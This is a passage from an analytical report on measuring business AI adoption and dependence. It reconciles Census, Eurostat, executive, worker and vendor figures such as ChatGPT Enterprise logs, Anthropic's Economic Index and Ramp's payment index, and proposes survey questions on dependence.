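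When the Census Bureau asked firms that November whether they used AI for any purpose, 17% said yes, half the projected share. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, hardly changed the American figure. Bick and colleagues suspect that the form of the question explains the gap. A manager who sees "speech recognition" on a list may remember the software that transcribes calls, but might not think of it when asked about AI in general. An earlier Census supplement that listed specific technologies did find more use than the bureau's standard question. The projection is rough because it assumes that American firms divide their AI use between production and other work as European firms do. The St. Louis Fed notes that starting from the 10% of October 2025 would give 45%, but no European country had a production rate above 9%, so that figure extends the pattern beyond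 the European data.

Differences in wording can reverse a comparison between countries. Eurostat's 20% is higher than the Census Bureau's 17%, but on the production question, the closest match between the two surveys in early 2025, the United States led by 7% to 4%. The United States also led in surveys of workers that Bick and colleagues ran in January and February 2026, in which 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. The six European countries surveyed ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom.

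### 18%, 41% and 78%

The three American estimates for late 2025 count different things.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Whoever completes the form for the business | AI in any function in the last two weeks | Firms | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI for the person's own job | Workers | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Any of seven kinds of AI at the firm | Employees, all of whom count if their firm uses AI | 78% |

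A retailer with 10,000 staff, of whom 3,000 use a chatbot at work, adds one to a count of firms that use AI, 3,000 to a count of workers who use it, and 10,000 to a count of people employed at firms that use it.

The 18% is a firm-weighted rate, which counts every firm equally. The 78% is employment-weighted, so each firm counts in proportion to its staff. Let *a* be 1 for a firm that uses AI and 0 for one that does not, and let *e* be its number of employees. The two rates are related by

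employment-weighted rate = firm-weighted rate + Cov(*a*, *e*) ÷ average *e*.

The rates differ because large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. If both were equally likely to use it, the covariance would be zero and the rates would match. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but 56% of employment, so weighting by employment instead of by firm multiplies their influence about sixtyfold.

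A Census working paper has done this calculation on the bureau's own data. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% with employment weights. Weighting therefore closes 14 of the 60 points between the unweighted Census figure and the executive survey's 78%. Counting every firm in the executive survey's sample equally lowers its figure by only nine points, to 69%.

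Multiplying each size group's October 2026 rate by its share of employment and adding the results gives a rough updated estimate of about 34%. That is probably too low, because the method applies the same rate to a firm with 300 employees as to one with 300,000. The same method would have given less than 30% for early 2026, when the bureau calculated 32%.

### The other 46 points

Other published rates fall between 32% and 78% and help explain the remaining 46-point gap. The executive survey also found that 54% of employees worked at firms using language models. The worker survey's figure of 41% is lower, which is consistent with that finding.

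| Rate in late 2025 | Result | Points added | Who is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI | 32% | | |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% | 9 | Workers whose employers did not report using AI |
| Employees of firms whose executives report language models | 54% | 13 | Colleagues who do not use generative AI themselves |
| Employees of firms whose executives report any AI | 78% | 24 | Staff of firms that have other AI, such as robots or image processing |

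The table roughly reconciles separate surveys, and its steps overlap. For example, the Census figure already includes some firms that use machine learning but no language model. The worker survey also includes government employees, whom the BTOS excludes.

Even so, if a firm counts as using AI whenever one of its workers does, the Census figure is at least nine points too low. It puts 32% of employees at AI-using firms, but that share cannot be smaller than the 41% of workers who use AI. At least a fifth of the workers who used generative AI had employers that should have answered yes to the Census Bureau by that standard but did not. Some of the people answering for those firms may not have known about this use, and others may have thought it too minor to mention.

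Allen attributes the gap mainly to sampling and the unit of analysis. More than a quarter of the responses to the executive survey came from firms with at least 250 employees, compared with about 2% of responses to the BTOS, and large firms use AI most. This certainly contributes, but Allen does not estimate how much, and the Census calculation suggests that weighting by employment accounts for less than a quarter of the gap. The size of the firms sampled cannot explain much of the rest, because only around 30% of the largest firms told the Census Bureau in early 2026 that they used AI, so no mixture of its size groups comes near 78%. Executives who agree to join a survey panel may be more interested in technology than others, but these data do not show by how much.

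Wording probably accounts for a large part of the 46-point gap. The executives saw a list of seven technologies, and 24 points of their total come from firms that use at least one of them but not language models. A person at such a firm might easily say no to a general question about "AI". The two-week window also widens the gap, because a firm that uses AI only to close its monthly accounts would answer no in about half of the Census surveys.

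Allen also suggests that businesses used to the stricter Census question may have kept applying its standard after the bureau relaxed it. The later results do not support this. In July 2026 the bureau replaced the sample with businesses that had not received the questionnaire for at least a year, if ever. If habit had been holding the rate down, the rate should have jumped, but it went from 21.5% to 21.8%.

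Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in a Census form. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and argue that executives are in the best position to answer. But Census respondents who realize they lack the information can choose "do not know." Even if every firm that did so in late 2025 was using AI, the Census rate would rise only from 18% to about 29%. Counting firms whose respondents wrongly believe they use no AI would raise it further, but no count of them exists.

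Germany is a useful place to test why surveys disagree, because two surveys there use similar lists of technologies and both seek out knowledgeable respondents. Eurostat's survey, which goes to the manager responsible for information technology, found that 26% of German firms used AI, while the executive survey found 65%. Bick and colleagues point out that respondents' ignorance can't easily explain this gap, and the similar lists rule out most of the effect of wording. Employment weighting explains some of the 39-point difference, and so does timing, since the executives answered later, but perhaps 20 points remain unexplained.

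Bick and colleagues suggest two reasons why the executive figures may be high. The samples seem to contain too many large firms, and executives answer a question about their own use of AI before one about the firm's. An executive who has just described using a chatbot may find it harder to say that the company uses no AI. Dropping the personal question for half of the sample would measure this effect. Pressure on senior leaders to report AI use could also raise the figures, but nobody has measured its effect, and the German comparison cannot separate it from the other two explanations.

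The Census figure therefore understates how common any use of AI is, and the executives' figure probably overstates it. In late 2025, the share of American employees whose firms used AI even slightly was most likely between 41% and 78%. The Census Bureau's 32% may be closer to the share whose firms used it substantially.

### McKinsey's nine in ten

The consulting firm McKinsey reports a higher rate than any of these. In its 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, that 36% of them worked for organizations with revenue above $1 billion, and that McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's contribution to world output.

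The gap between McKinsey's figure and the Census Bureau's comes more from who answers than from how the question is worded. McKinsey's "regularly" is stricter than the bureau's single use in two weeks, and "at least one business function" is close to the wording the bureau adopted in 2025. But more than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, and very few such firms can have billion-dollar revenues. McKinsey's weights correct for the mix of countries but do not make the respondents a cross-section of firms. The result describes the organizations of people who answer McKinsey's surveys, many of them very large, and it would be a mistake to read it as 90% of businesses.

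### Which rate answers which question

| Question | Best available rate |
|---|---|
| How many US businesses use AI? | 24.6% in early October 2026, in the last BTOS before the renaming |
| How many US workers use generative AI for their jobs? | 43% in early 2026, from the worker survey by Bick and colleagues |
| What share of US employees work at firms that use AI? | Between 32% (Census) and 78% (executives) in late 2025 |
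| How many EU firms with at least ten employees use AI? | 20% in 2025, from Eurostat |
| Are US firms ahead of European ones? | Yes, by 7% to 4% in early 2025, for AI used in production |

Allen recommends using the executive survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI through their jobs. This is sensible because an executive who says the firm uses AI may be thinking of one team, while the employment-weighted rate counts everyone in the company. An estimate of how many people could be using AI next year might start from the 78%, but it should start well below that for how many firms would notice an AI outage.

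The safest way to measure the speed of adoption is to use a single survey with fixed wording. The Census Bureau's second series rose 7.3 points in just under 11 months, from 17.3% to 24.6%. A chart that joined the results from all three wordings would show adoption growing about twice as fast, from 10% in October 2025 to 25% a year later.

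## How deeply do surveyed firms say they use AI?

The Census Bureau's main survey records only whether a firm uses AI. From late November 2025 to February 2026, the bureau asked extra questions about how firms used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers to measure AI use at three layers: the firm, the business function and the worker's task.

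### Firms, functions and tasks

The extra questions, called the AI supplement, went once to every business in the sample. About 117,000 answered, a response rate of close to 10%. Something like 20,000 of those businesses used AI, and the detailed results come from them. The response rate leaves the same doubt as in the main survey, and the questionnaire's length may add to it, since the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) takes about 20 minutes.

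Of the firms surveyed, 18% said they used AI, and 22% expected to be using it within six months. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share already using AI was 50% to 60%.

The supplement listed 15 business functions, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Firms that used AI did so most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). They were least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing. Most (57%) used it in three functions or fewer.

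A count of functions measures breadth, which is only one part of depth. The invented insurer uses AI only to settle claims, so it would fall among the 57%. A firm that has tried a chatbot once in each of six departments would appear to use AI more deeply.

At the task layer, the supplement asked what workers did with AI, even outside the firm's formal processes. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, which employ 41% of staff. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, the most commonly reported tasks were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analyzing documents (47%). Again, most firms (65%) reported three tasks or fewer.

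Workers used AI at 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms counted themselves as users, so at least 5% of firms had workers using AI without counting themselves as users. Other firms used AI without any worker using it, as a bank might with an automated fraud check. John Haltiwanger, who co-wrote the study, said in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the gap between firms and workers was smaller than the researchers had expected.

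The supplement also asked what firms had changed in order to use AI. By Tabarrok's tally of the public data, 64% of adopters had changed nothing, 15% had trained existing staff and 15% had built new workflows. Just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. The share with new workflows is the closest figure in any of these surveys to a rate of integration. In May 2026, Gallup similarly concluded from employees' responses that for most of them, AI improved productivity within existing workflows and did not lead to new ones.

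Most firms said AI helped people with their work instead of doing it for them. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% used AI only to augment tasks, meaning to help with work people still do, and that 91% used it to augment at least some tasks. Tabarrok gives lower figures for AI-using firms, with 44% saying it supplemented an employee's work, 10% that it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% that it performed a task nobody had been doing. The two sets of percentages probably describe different groups of firms. If Bonney and colleagues counted only firms that reported some effect on tasks, both sets are consistent with about half of AI-using firms noticing no effect on tasks.

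Only 2.0% of firms said AI had decreased their total employment over six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 95.7% reported no change. These are almost certainly shares of AI-using firms, because when the bureau asked the same question two years earlier, 5.4% reported an increase or decrease, even though only about 5% of all firms used AI.

Multiplying each answer by the 18% of firms that used AI gives a rough picture of the whole economy.

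| Answer in winter 2025–26 | Share of AI-using firms | Rough share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI in at least one function | 100% | 18% |
| Uses AI in four or more functions | 43% | 8% |
| Built new workflows for AI | 15% | 3% |
| AI performs a task an employee used to do | 10% | 2% |
| Cut jobs because of AI | 2% | 0.4% |
| AI took over "a large number" of employees' tasks | 0.7% | 0.1% |

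The last two rows show that more firms cut jobs because of AI than had AI take over a large number of tasks, so most of the firms that cut jobs did so after a smaller change or because they expected a larger one. Among firms where AI had replaced some tasks, though, the share reporting a large number rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years, and the share reporting a moderate number rose from 13% to 22%. The bureau surveyed different firms in the two supplements and broadened its definition of use in between, so this is weak evidence that any particular firm came to use AI more deeply.

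### Which kinds of use go with job cuts

The most useful result for measuring depth comes from a regression, a calculation that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others fixed. In simplified form:

chance of reporting AI job cuts = *a* + *b*₁ × functions using AI + *b*₂ × operational investment + *b*₃ × worker tasks using AI

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms are more likely to say they have cut jobs if they use AI in more functions or have made more operational investments in it, such as training, new workflows and extra computing power. Among firms that are equal on both measures, it finds no significant relationship between the number of tasks workers use AI for and the likelihood of reporting job cuts.

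This supports the distinction between heavy use and dependence. Staff may write with a chatbot all day without changing how their firm is organized, as at the marketing agency that could carry on without it at a slower pace. Firms that spread AI across functions and spend money on reorganizing have more often changed who does the work. Haltiwanger described the firms reporting job losses as the ones making large organizational changes. If those firms have let go of the people who could take the work back, they have also lost part of their fallback. An analyst who can ask a company only two questions should therefore ask which processes it rebuilt and what it spent on them, rather than how many employees use a chatbot.

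But the regression shows only a correlation, which could arise in several ways without AI causing the cuts. A new chief executive who wants a leaner company may introduce AI and cut staff at the same time, and would have cut staff anyway. A firm that has already shrunk may spread AI across its departments to cover for the missing people. The outcome also relies on managers' opinions of whether AI reduced employment, and a manager who has just reported using AI in nine functions is more likely to credit it with a cut than one who reported using it in two.

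Poor business conditions are a less convincing explanation for the job cuts, because Bonney and colleagues also found that firms with broader AI integration reported better commercial performance. The few that cut jobs could still be the weaker performers in that group.

The zero on worker tasks also does not rule out an indirect effect on jobs. Employees may start using a chatbot on their own, their firm may then build it into a process, and job cuts may follow. Because the regression holds functions and investment fixed, it would attribute those cuts to the process, even though workers' own use came first. Following the same firms over several years would help establish the order of events. The planned repeat of the supplement will not do this by itself, because the bureau replaces its whole sample every year.

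### What executives report

Executives also describe limited effects from AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of nearly 6,000 executives, an average of 69% of firms across the four countries used AI, most commonly to generate text. More than two-thirds of the respondents, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, used it themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours, but their own use is a poor measure of how much their companies rely on AI.

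More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee. These answers compare the firm with what it would have been had it never used AI, so they don't measure dependence, which is how much the firm would lose if its AI disappeared now. Suppose a bank replaces a rule-based fraud filter with an AI model that works equally well, then scraps the filter. Its productivity hasn't changed, and its executive can truthfully report no effect, but the bank can no longer release payments without AI.

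Executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% and lowering employment by 0.7%. US employees who answered the same question expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%. Only 75% of executives expect their firms to use AI by then, compared with 69% whose firms use it now. If they are right, most of the gain has to come from deeper use at firms that already have AI, which surveys that track only the adoption rate would miss.

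Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and called adoption "widespread but shallow." Firms bought little capital of their own, and most adopters rented AI from outside providers. Investment is therefore a limited sign of depth. A retailer that sends every customer inquiry to a rented model may buy no equipment, yet it would be in serious trouble if the provider had an outage.

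The same researchers found that larger job reductions were concentrated among larger firms, while Haltiwanger said the 2% figure was about the same for large firms as for others. Both can be true because the Census question records only whether a firm cut jobs, so a firm that cut 5,000 jobs counts the same as a firm that cut one.

### What workers report

Workers can say how often they use AI, which few executives know. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees from February 2026. Half used AI at work at least occasionally, 28% used it at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily, so about a quarter of users were daily users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports the same share of daily users among people who use generative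 AI, counting personal use as well as work. In late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 9% of workers used generative AI every workday.

The share of work hours in which people use AI is a finer measure. The Real-Time Population Survey asks about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter about their work, including their use of generative AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, and it assisted 6.3% of all work hours. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that people who used it had its help for about 16% of their hours.

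The share of hours assisted by AI has risen from 4.1% in late 2024, mostly because more people use AI. The same division for late 2024 gives about 15%, and *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly hours among work users were flat over the period. The FRED Blog instead concludes from the rise that existing users are using AI more heavily.

Bick and colleagues also measured depth by task. They asked nearly 14,000 workers for their occupations and showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that occupation from a Labor Department database. They then asked which of these tasks the worker performed and which the worker regularly did with generative AI. The average worker performed 4.7 of the ten.

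In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used generative AI. But in fewer than 3% of tasks did more than half of the people doing the task use AI for it. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. If firms everywhere had made AI a default step in a task, nearly everyone who does that task would report using it, and no task in the survey reached that level. The rates average over employers, so AI could still be fully integrated into a task at some firms and unused at others.

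Whether a worker used AI for a task depended more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explained about 11% of the variation, and adding a separate term for each worker raised this to 44%. Age, sex, race and education added almost nothing. Each worker's term also includes the effects of their employer, such as its licenses and rules, so the increase can't be attributed to personal habit alone. Users who had already been using generative AI six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks than comparable newcomers did. Newcomers may use it for more tasks as they gain practice, but early users may also have been keener from the start.

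A simple model in the study shows how breadth and depth combine. The gain in total output is

*G* = Σ *ω*ₜ × *a*ₜ × *g*ₜ,

where *ω*ₜ is a task's share of all work, *a*ₜ is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and *g*ₜ is how much more productive AI makes them. If a task makes up 5% of all work, 60% of the people doing it use AI, and AI makes them 20% more productive, that task adds 0.6% to output.

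If AI vanished and everyone could return to the old way of working, the economy would lose this same gain. As a share of output with AI, the loss would be *G* ÷ (1 + *G*), the workforce-wide dependence measure D(T). One question in the survey addresses this loss directly. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report asking people who had used generative AI in the past week how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The additional hours equaled 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

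If people could not work those extra hours, they would produce about 2% less. Workers who used AI that week would produce about 5% less, a loss of a little over two hours' work in a 40-hour week. By this measure, losing the AI tools that workers knowingly use would be a nuisance for most employers in spring 2026.

The true loss could be well above 2%, for three reasons. The highest answer option is "more than 4" additional hours, so a programmer who would need 30 gives the same answer as a colleague who would need five. The question also assumes that people could do the work without AI, but someone who uses AI to write code beyond their own skills could not. Finally, it leaves out any AI system that runs without a worker using it.

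### What respondents cannot see

About 30% of customer service representatives and 34% of insurance claims clerks used generative AI at work, while ratings of what the technology could do in their jobs predicted 61% for both. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential data, compliance rules and weak incentives hold these workers back. The gap could also arise because AI handles some cases before any worker sees them, though their data can't test this. For example, a survey of the invented insurer's remaining clerks, who decide their claims by hand, would find no AI use.

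AI inside bought software is also easy to miss. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) warns that workers may not know they use it. Bick and colleagues treat their adoption figures as a lower bound for this reason, and give automatic writing suggestions as an example. A manager can also miss it when a payroll supplier adds a model in a routine update. The firm has bought nothing new and changed no procedure, so it may answer that it doesn't use AI, or that it uses AI but has changed nothing, as 64% of adopters did.

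Like the main survey, the Census supplement seems to miss much of the AI use that workers notice. In the supplement, firms employing 41% of staff reported AI use by workers. In the same winter, 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they personally used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be right only if almost everyone at those firms used AI and almost nobody elsewhere did. Only the worker survey includes public employees, and they are too few to account for the discrepancy.

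Survey answers also depend on memory, which adds error. The figures for assisted hours start from how many workdays people recall using AI in the past week (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). Few people could say accurately how long they spent on a dozen short questions scattered over a day. Time saved is even harder to estimate, because respondents have to imagine how long the week's work would have taken without AI, and nobody timed the work they did. Executives asked about three years have to make the same kind of estimate for a whole company.

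These errors can make a survey overstate a firm's reliance on chatbots and understate the same firm's reliance on automated systems. Workers whose bosses expect enthusiasm may overstate how much time a chatbot saves. Respondents also overlook AI that works out of sight, so surveys understate use, especially the kind that creates dependence.

### Questions that would measure dependence

None of these surveys asks firms what they would lose if the AI stopped working, which is what defines dependence. Adding a few questions would bring a survey much closer to measuring dependence.

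| Question for a firm | What the answer would add |
|---|---|
| If your AI systems stopped working tomorrow, how much less would you produce in the first day, week and month? | A direct estimate of D(T) over three periods |
| In your most important process, what share of cases passes through AI without an employee choosing to use it? | Background automation that workers never see |
| What would you use instead, and when did you last try it? | Whether the fallback exists outside a planning document |
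| How many current employees could do this work without AI? | Skills that disappear when experienced staff leave |
| How many of your AI systems rely on the same supplier? | Failures that would happen together |

To the first question, the marketing agency would answer about 6% for a week, and the insurer 70%. These answers would separate the two firms more clearly than any count of functions, tasks or users.

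Firms that have never been without their AI could only guess how they would cope, and the person who runs the claims department would guess better than the finance director. The survey would get at least some answers based on experience if it asked when an AI system last failed during working hours and what happened to output that day. A "do not know" would also be informative, because a firm that cannot say how it would cope without AI has probably not rehearsed doing so.

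The Census Bureau has proposed repeating the supplement with small changes, according to *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey*. It also wants to move three AI questions into its regular questionnaire, including one on generative AI use and one on how AI affects the number of employees. Asking about employment regularly would show whether the share of firms cutting jobs rises above 2%. But a firm can come to depend on AI without dismissing anyone if its business grows and AI does all the additional work. Asking even one panel of 200,000 businesses the first question in the table would give the first national estimate of how many firms are in that position.

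## What do usage logs and payment records add?

Survey answers depend on what people remember, notice and are willing to admit. AI products record how they are used (telemetry), and companies' card transactions and invoices show what they pay AI suppliers. These records don't rely on memory, and analysts can often see them within weeks. But each set covers only the customers of the company that keeps it, and most of the published figures come from companies that sell AI or tools for managing it.

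### How the definition of a user sets the number

The six-level scale took its thresholds for use (one action in 28 days) and regular use (nine of twelve weeks) from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The regular-use threshold comes from a scheme Young describes, which sorts staff into five tiers (non-user, low, novice, habitual and power). Habitual users meet that threshold, and power users also average 15 or more actions a week.

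Suppose every employee of a company has a one-in-five chance of using Copilot on any working day, so each uses it about once a week. The same behavior produces four very different rates.

| Definition of a user | Share of staff who meet it |
|---|---|
| Used it today | 20% |
| Used it in at least nine of the past twelve weeks | 41% |
| Used it in the past week | 67% |
| Used it in the past 28 days | 99% |

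All the employees in this example are alike, and whether one reaches nine weeks is a matter of chance, so a manager would be wrong to conclude from the 41% that some employees have formed a habit and others haven't.

A reported usage rate depends heavily on its denominator. If a company with 10,000 employees buys 500 licenses and 450 people use them, it can truthfully report either that 90% of license holders are active or that 4.5% of employees are.

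A threshold is more useful if it predicts something. Young gives the example of the messaging service Slack, whose founder said that 93% of teams that had exchanged 2,000 messages were still using it. That threshold predicts whether a team will stay a customer, which is what Slack wanted to know, but it doesn't show that the team works differently. Microsoft says its rule for habitual use draws on research into habits and on its own data, but Young notes that Microsoft cites no published study.

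ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity, has tried to measure depth directly. Young reports that in ActivTrak's data on more than 120,000 workers, 82% of AI users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% reached a level that ActivTrak considers consistently embedded in their work. In another ActivTrak analysis, 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. ActivTrak has a commercial interest in such results, because employers who believe most AI use is shallow have a reason to buy software that measures it.

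The 2% also depends on the threshold ActivTrak sets for "embedded," and time spent in an AI tool is a poor measure of how much work the tool does. An analyst may need one minute to request a report that would have taken a day to write, and an agent that works in the background for three hours adds almost nothing to the time its user spends in the tool. This is probably one reason ActivTrak's figures look so much lower than the survey result that people who use generative AI have its help for about 16% of their hours. The pattern of wide but light use is believable, since the Census supplement suggests the same, but the exact 2% deserves little weight.

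### Growth inside ChatGPT's business customers

*How Organizations Use AI* is the most detailed public study of one vendor's logs. It covers ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy and manage centrally. For each customer, the researchers linked weekly usage, employees' job titles, an automatic classification of the purpose of their messages and, for US public companies, financial accounts. All five researchers worked for OpenAI, two as paid contractors, so they had access that outsiders lack, but their employer benefits from evidence of growth.

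Customers' output tokens, the units of text that the system wrote for them, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted by June 2025, they grew about fourfold. If the June 2025 total is set at 1, existing customers added three of the six units of growth, so about half of the growth would not show up in an adoption rate.

It is less clear that those firms came to rely on ChatGPT four times as much. Token use is a product:

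output tokens = active users × messages per user × tokens per message.

If each factor rises by 60%, the total roughly quadruples. The first two factors reflect what people do, but tokens per message can rise because a new model writes longer answers. The study also found that use accelerated in early 2026 for every group of customers at once, whether they had joined recently or two years earlier. The researchers take this as a sign that something affected customers in general, possibly a change in the product. If firms had simply been learning from experience, the older customers should have accelerated earlier.

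The researchers avoid relying on any single figure by using four measures of intensity.

| Measure | What a high value means |
|---|---|
| Weekly active users per employee | Much of the workforce uses it |
| Messages per employee in weeks of use | The firm sends many messages for its size |
| Messages per active user | Those who use it do so often |
| Output tokens per employee | It generates a lot of text for the firm's size |

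If half the staff at a 100-person firm each send ChatGPT ten messages a week, the firm averages five messages per employee. A 1,000-person firm where only a tenth of the staff use ChatGPT, sending fifty messages each, has the same average.

Larger companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but they scored lower on the three measures that divide by the number of employees. They did not score significantly lower on messages per active user. So their users are about as active as those at smaller companies, but make up a smaller share of the workforce. A supermarket chain would show this pattern if it bought licenses for its head office but not for its checkout staff. The logs therefore support the earlier caution against reading much into a large firm's "yes" in a survey.

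The logs leave out a firm's use of ChatGPT through personal accounts, of OpenAI's models through the API, and of other vendors' AI tools. The study counts a public company without a matching ChatGPT Enterprise account as a non-adopter, even if its staff use a competitor's model all day.

Message counts also don't measure importance. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer. But one message from a finance chief about an acquisition could matter more to the company than a trainee's messages for a whole week. The messages also covered many kinds of work, with documentation, technical work and correspondence prominent in every industry, which suggests that employees were using ChatGPT as a general tool when it suited them. If a company had made ChatGPT a fixed step in its claims process, claims would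 dominate its messages, though such a company would more likely use the API.

### What Anthropic counts as automation

When a company builds AI into its own software, that use is recorded in the AI provider's API traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of this data. Its Economic Index uses automated classifiers to sort samples of Claude's conversations and API traffic. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic counts an exchange as automation if Claude does a task with little or no input from the user. The two patterns that qualify are plain instructions, such as "translate this document," and feedback loops, in which a user asks for an edit and then for small corrections. Anthropic counts more collaborative exchanges as augmentation.

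In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of its API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of uses on its chat website, Claude.ai. Some of this difference comes from the form of the product, since a program that calls an API typically sends a request and accepts the answer, while a person in a chat can question the answer.

The 77% therefore doesn't measure how much work businesses have handed over to AI. If an insurer's software sends Claude each claim to summarize, and a clerk reads the summary and decides the claim, the request still looks automated. An employee who has Claude translate one menu before a business trip also produces an automated exchange. The classification doesn't show how often a company repeats a task or what it does with the answer.

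A later rise or fall in this share would also be hard to interpret, because both the traffic and the sampling method have changed. The Decoder reports that by February 2026 coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up a growing part of the traffic. Suppose 77% of ordinary API requests and 50% of coding sessions are automated. If coding sessions grew from none of the sample to 30% of it, the overall share would fall from 77% to 69%, even if no business stopped automating any task. Anthropic has also switched from seven-day samples to continuous sampling. It could separate changes in behavior from changes in measurement by applying the same classifier to the same group of customers at two dates.

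The January 2026 edition, based on data from the previous November, introduced a finer measure, which estimates how much autonomy users give Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The June edition rates this autonomy from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in Anthropic's other apps. About a third of this gap arose because people used Claude Code for different work, and the rest because they delegated more to it when doing the same kind of work. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the other apps and a single human prompt in Claude Code.

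The gap remained, at 0.26 points, when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models. The product in which a company uses a model therefore affects how much its staff delegate, so it helps an analyst to know which product the company bought. A blog post produced from one prompt still falls short of integration, because a person has to decide to ask for it.

### How Ramp detects AI payments

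Payment records cover many vendors. Ramp, a US company that provides businesses with payment cards and bill-payment software, produces a monthly AI index from its customers' transactions. Ramp's models search the merchant names and individual items on receipts and invoices for AI subscriptions, tokens and API charges. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product, regardless of the amount.

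By this measure, 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid for AI in September 2026. The Census Bureau's rate for all US businesses a few weeks later was 24.6%. Ramp's rates were 50% for small businesses and 66% for large ones, both well above the Census rates for every size group, so firm size does not explain the difference. Industry matters more. Ramp's rate ranged from 80% in the information sector to 33% in hotels and restaurants, so a sample with many software companies will have a high average.

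The sample has more than 85,000 businesses, but they are all Ramp's customers, and nobody has adjusted the index to represent businesses across the country. A firm that has moved its expenses to a modern payments platform is probably quicker to try other software too. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) therefore overgeneralizes when it summarizes the index as showing that more than half of all businesses paid for AI.

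Ramp's argument that surveys undercount is reasonable, though. Its figures leave out free tools and employees' personal accounts, and the FRED Blog notes that they also miss AI features inside other software. These omissions lower the measured rate while the choice of sample raises it, and the size of each effect is unknown. The index is better at showing changes over time, as long as the mix of customers stays similar. It rose by 12.1 percentage points in the year to September 2026.

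### Spending per employee

Ramp shifted its focus from AI adoption to AI spending in 2026, arguing in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%." Its own index was only a little above half at the time. The change was still worthwhile because spending varies enormously.

In September 2026 the median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month. The median was $813 among the top 10% of paying firms and $9,568 among the top 1%, about 600 times the overall median. The adoption rate counts each of these firms once, however much it spends. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the gap widened slightly in October, when the median was $16.32 overall and roughly $10,200 among the top 1%. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, also estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the business revenue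 of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of those businesses are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies.

If 55.9% of 85,000 firms pay for AI, the top 1% of payers is about 475 firms. Total AI spending is therefore a poor guide to the typical business. It could double because a few hundred software companies run more coding agents, while the other 47,000 payers change nothing.

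Similarly, an Atlanta Fed (2026) survey found that more than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top 10% planned to spend at least $2,800. The $200 is about $17 a month, close to Ramp's median. The survey's 14-fold gap looks smaller than Ramp's partly because $2,800 is the minimum for the top group, while Ramp reports the median within that group.

Ramp also divides spending by department. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks this may reflect customer service chatbots. If so, the increase would be more useful for measuring dependence than another month of growth in coding, because answering customers is part of a firm's daily operations. But the department figures are new, and because so few firms do most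 of the spending, one or two large projects could explain much of the increase.

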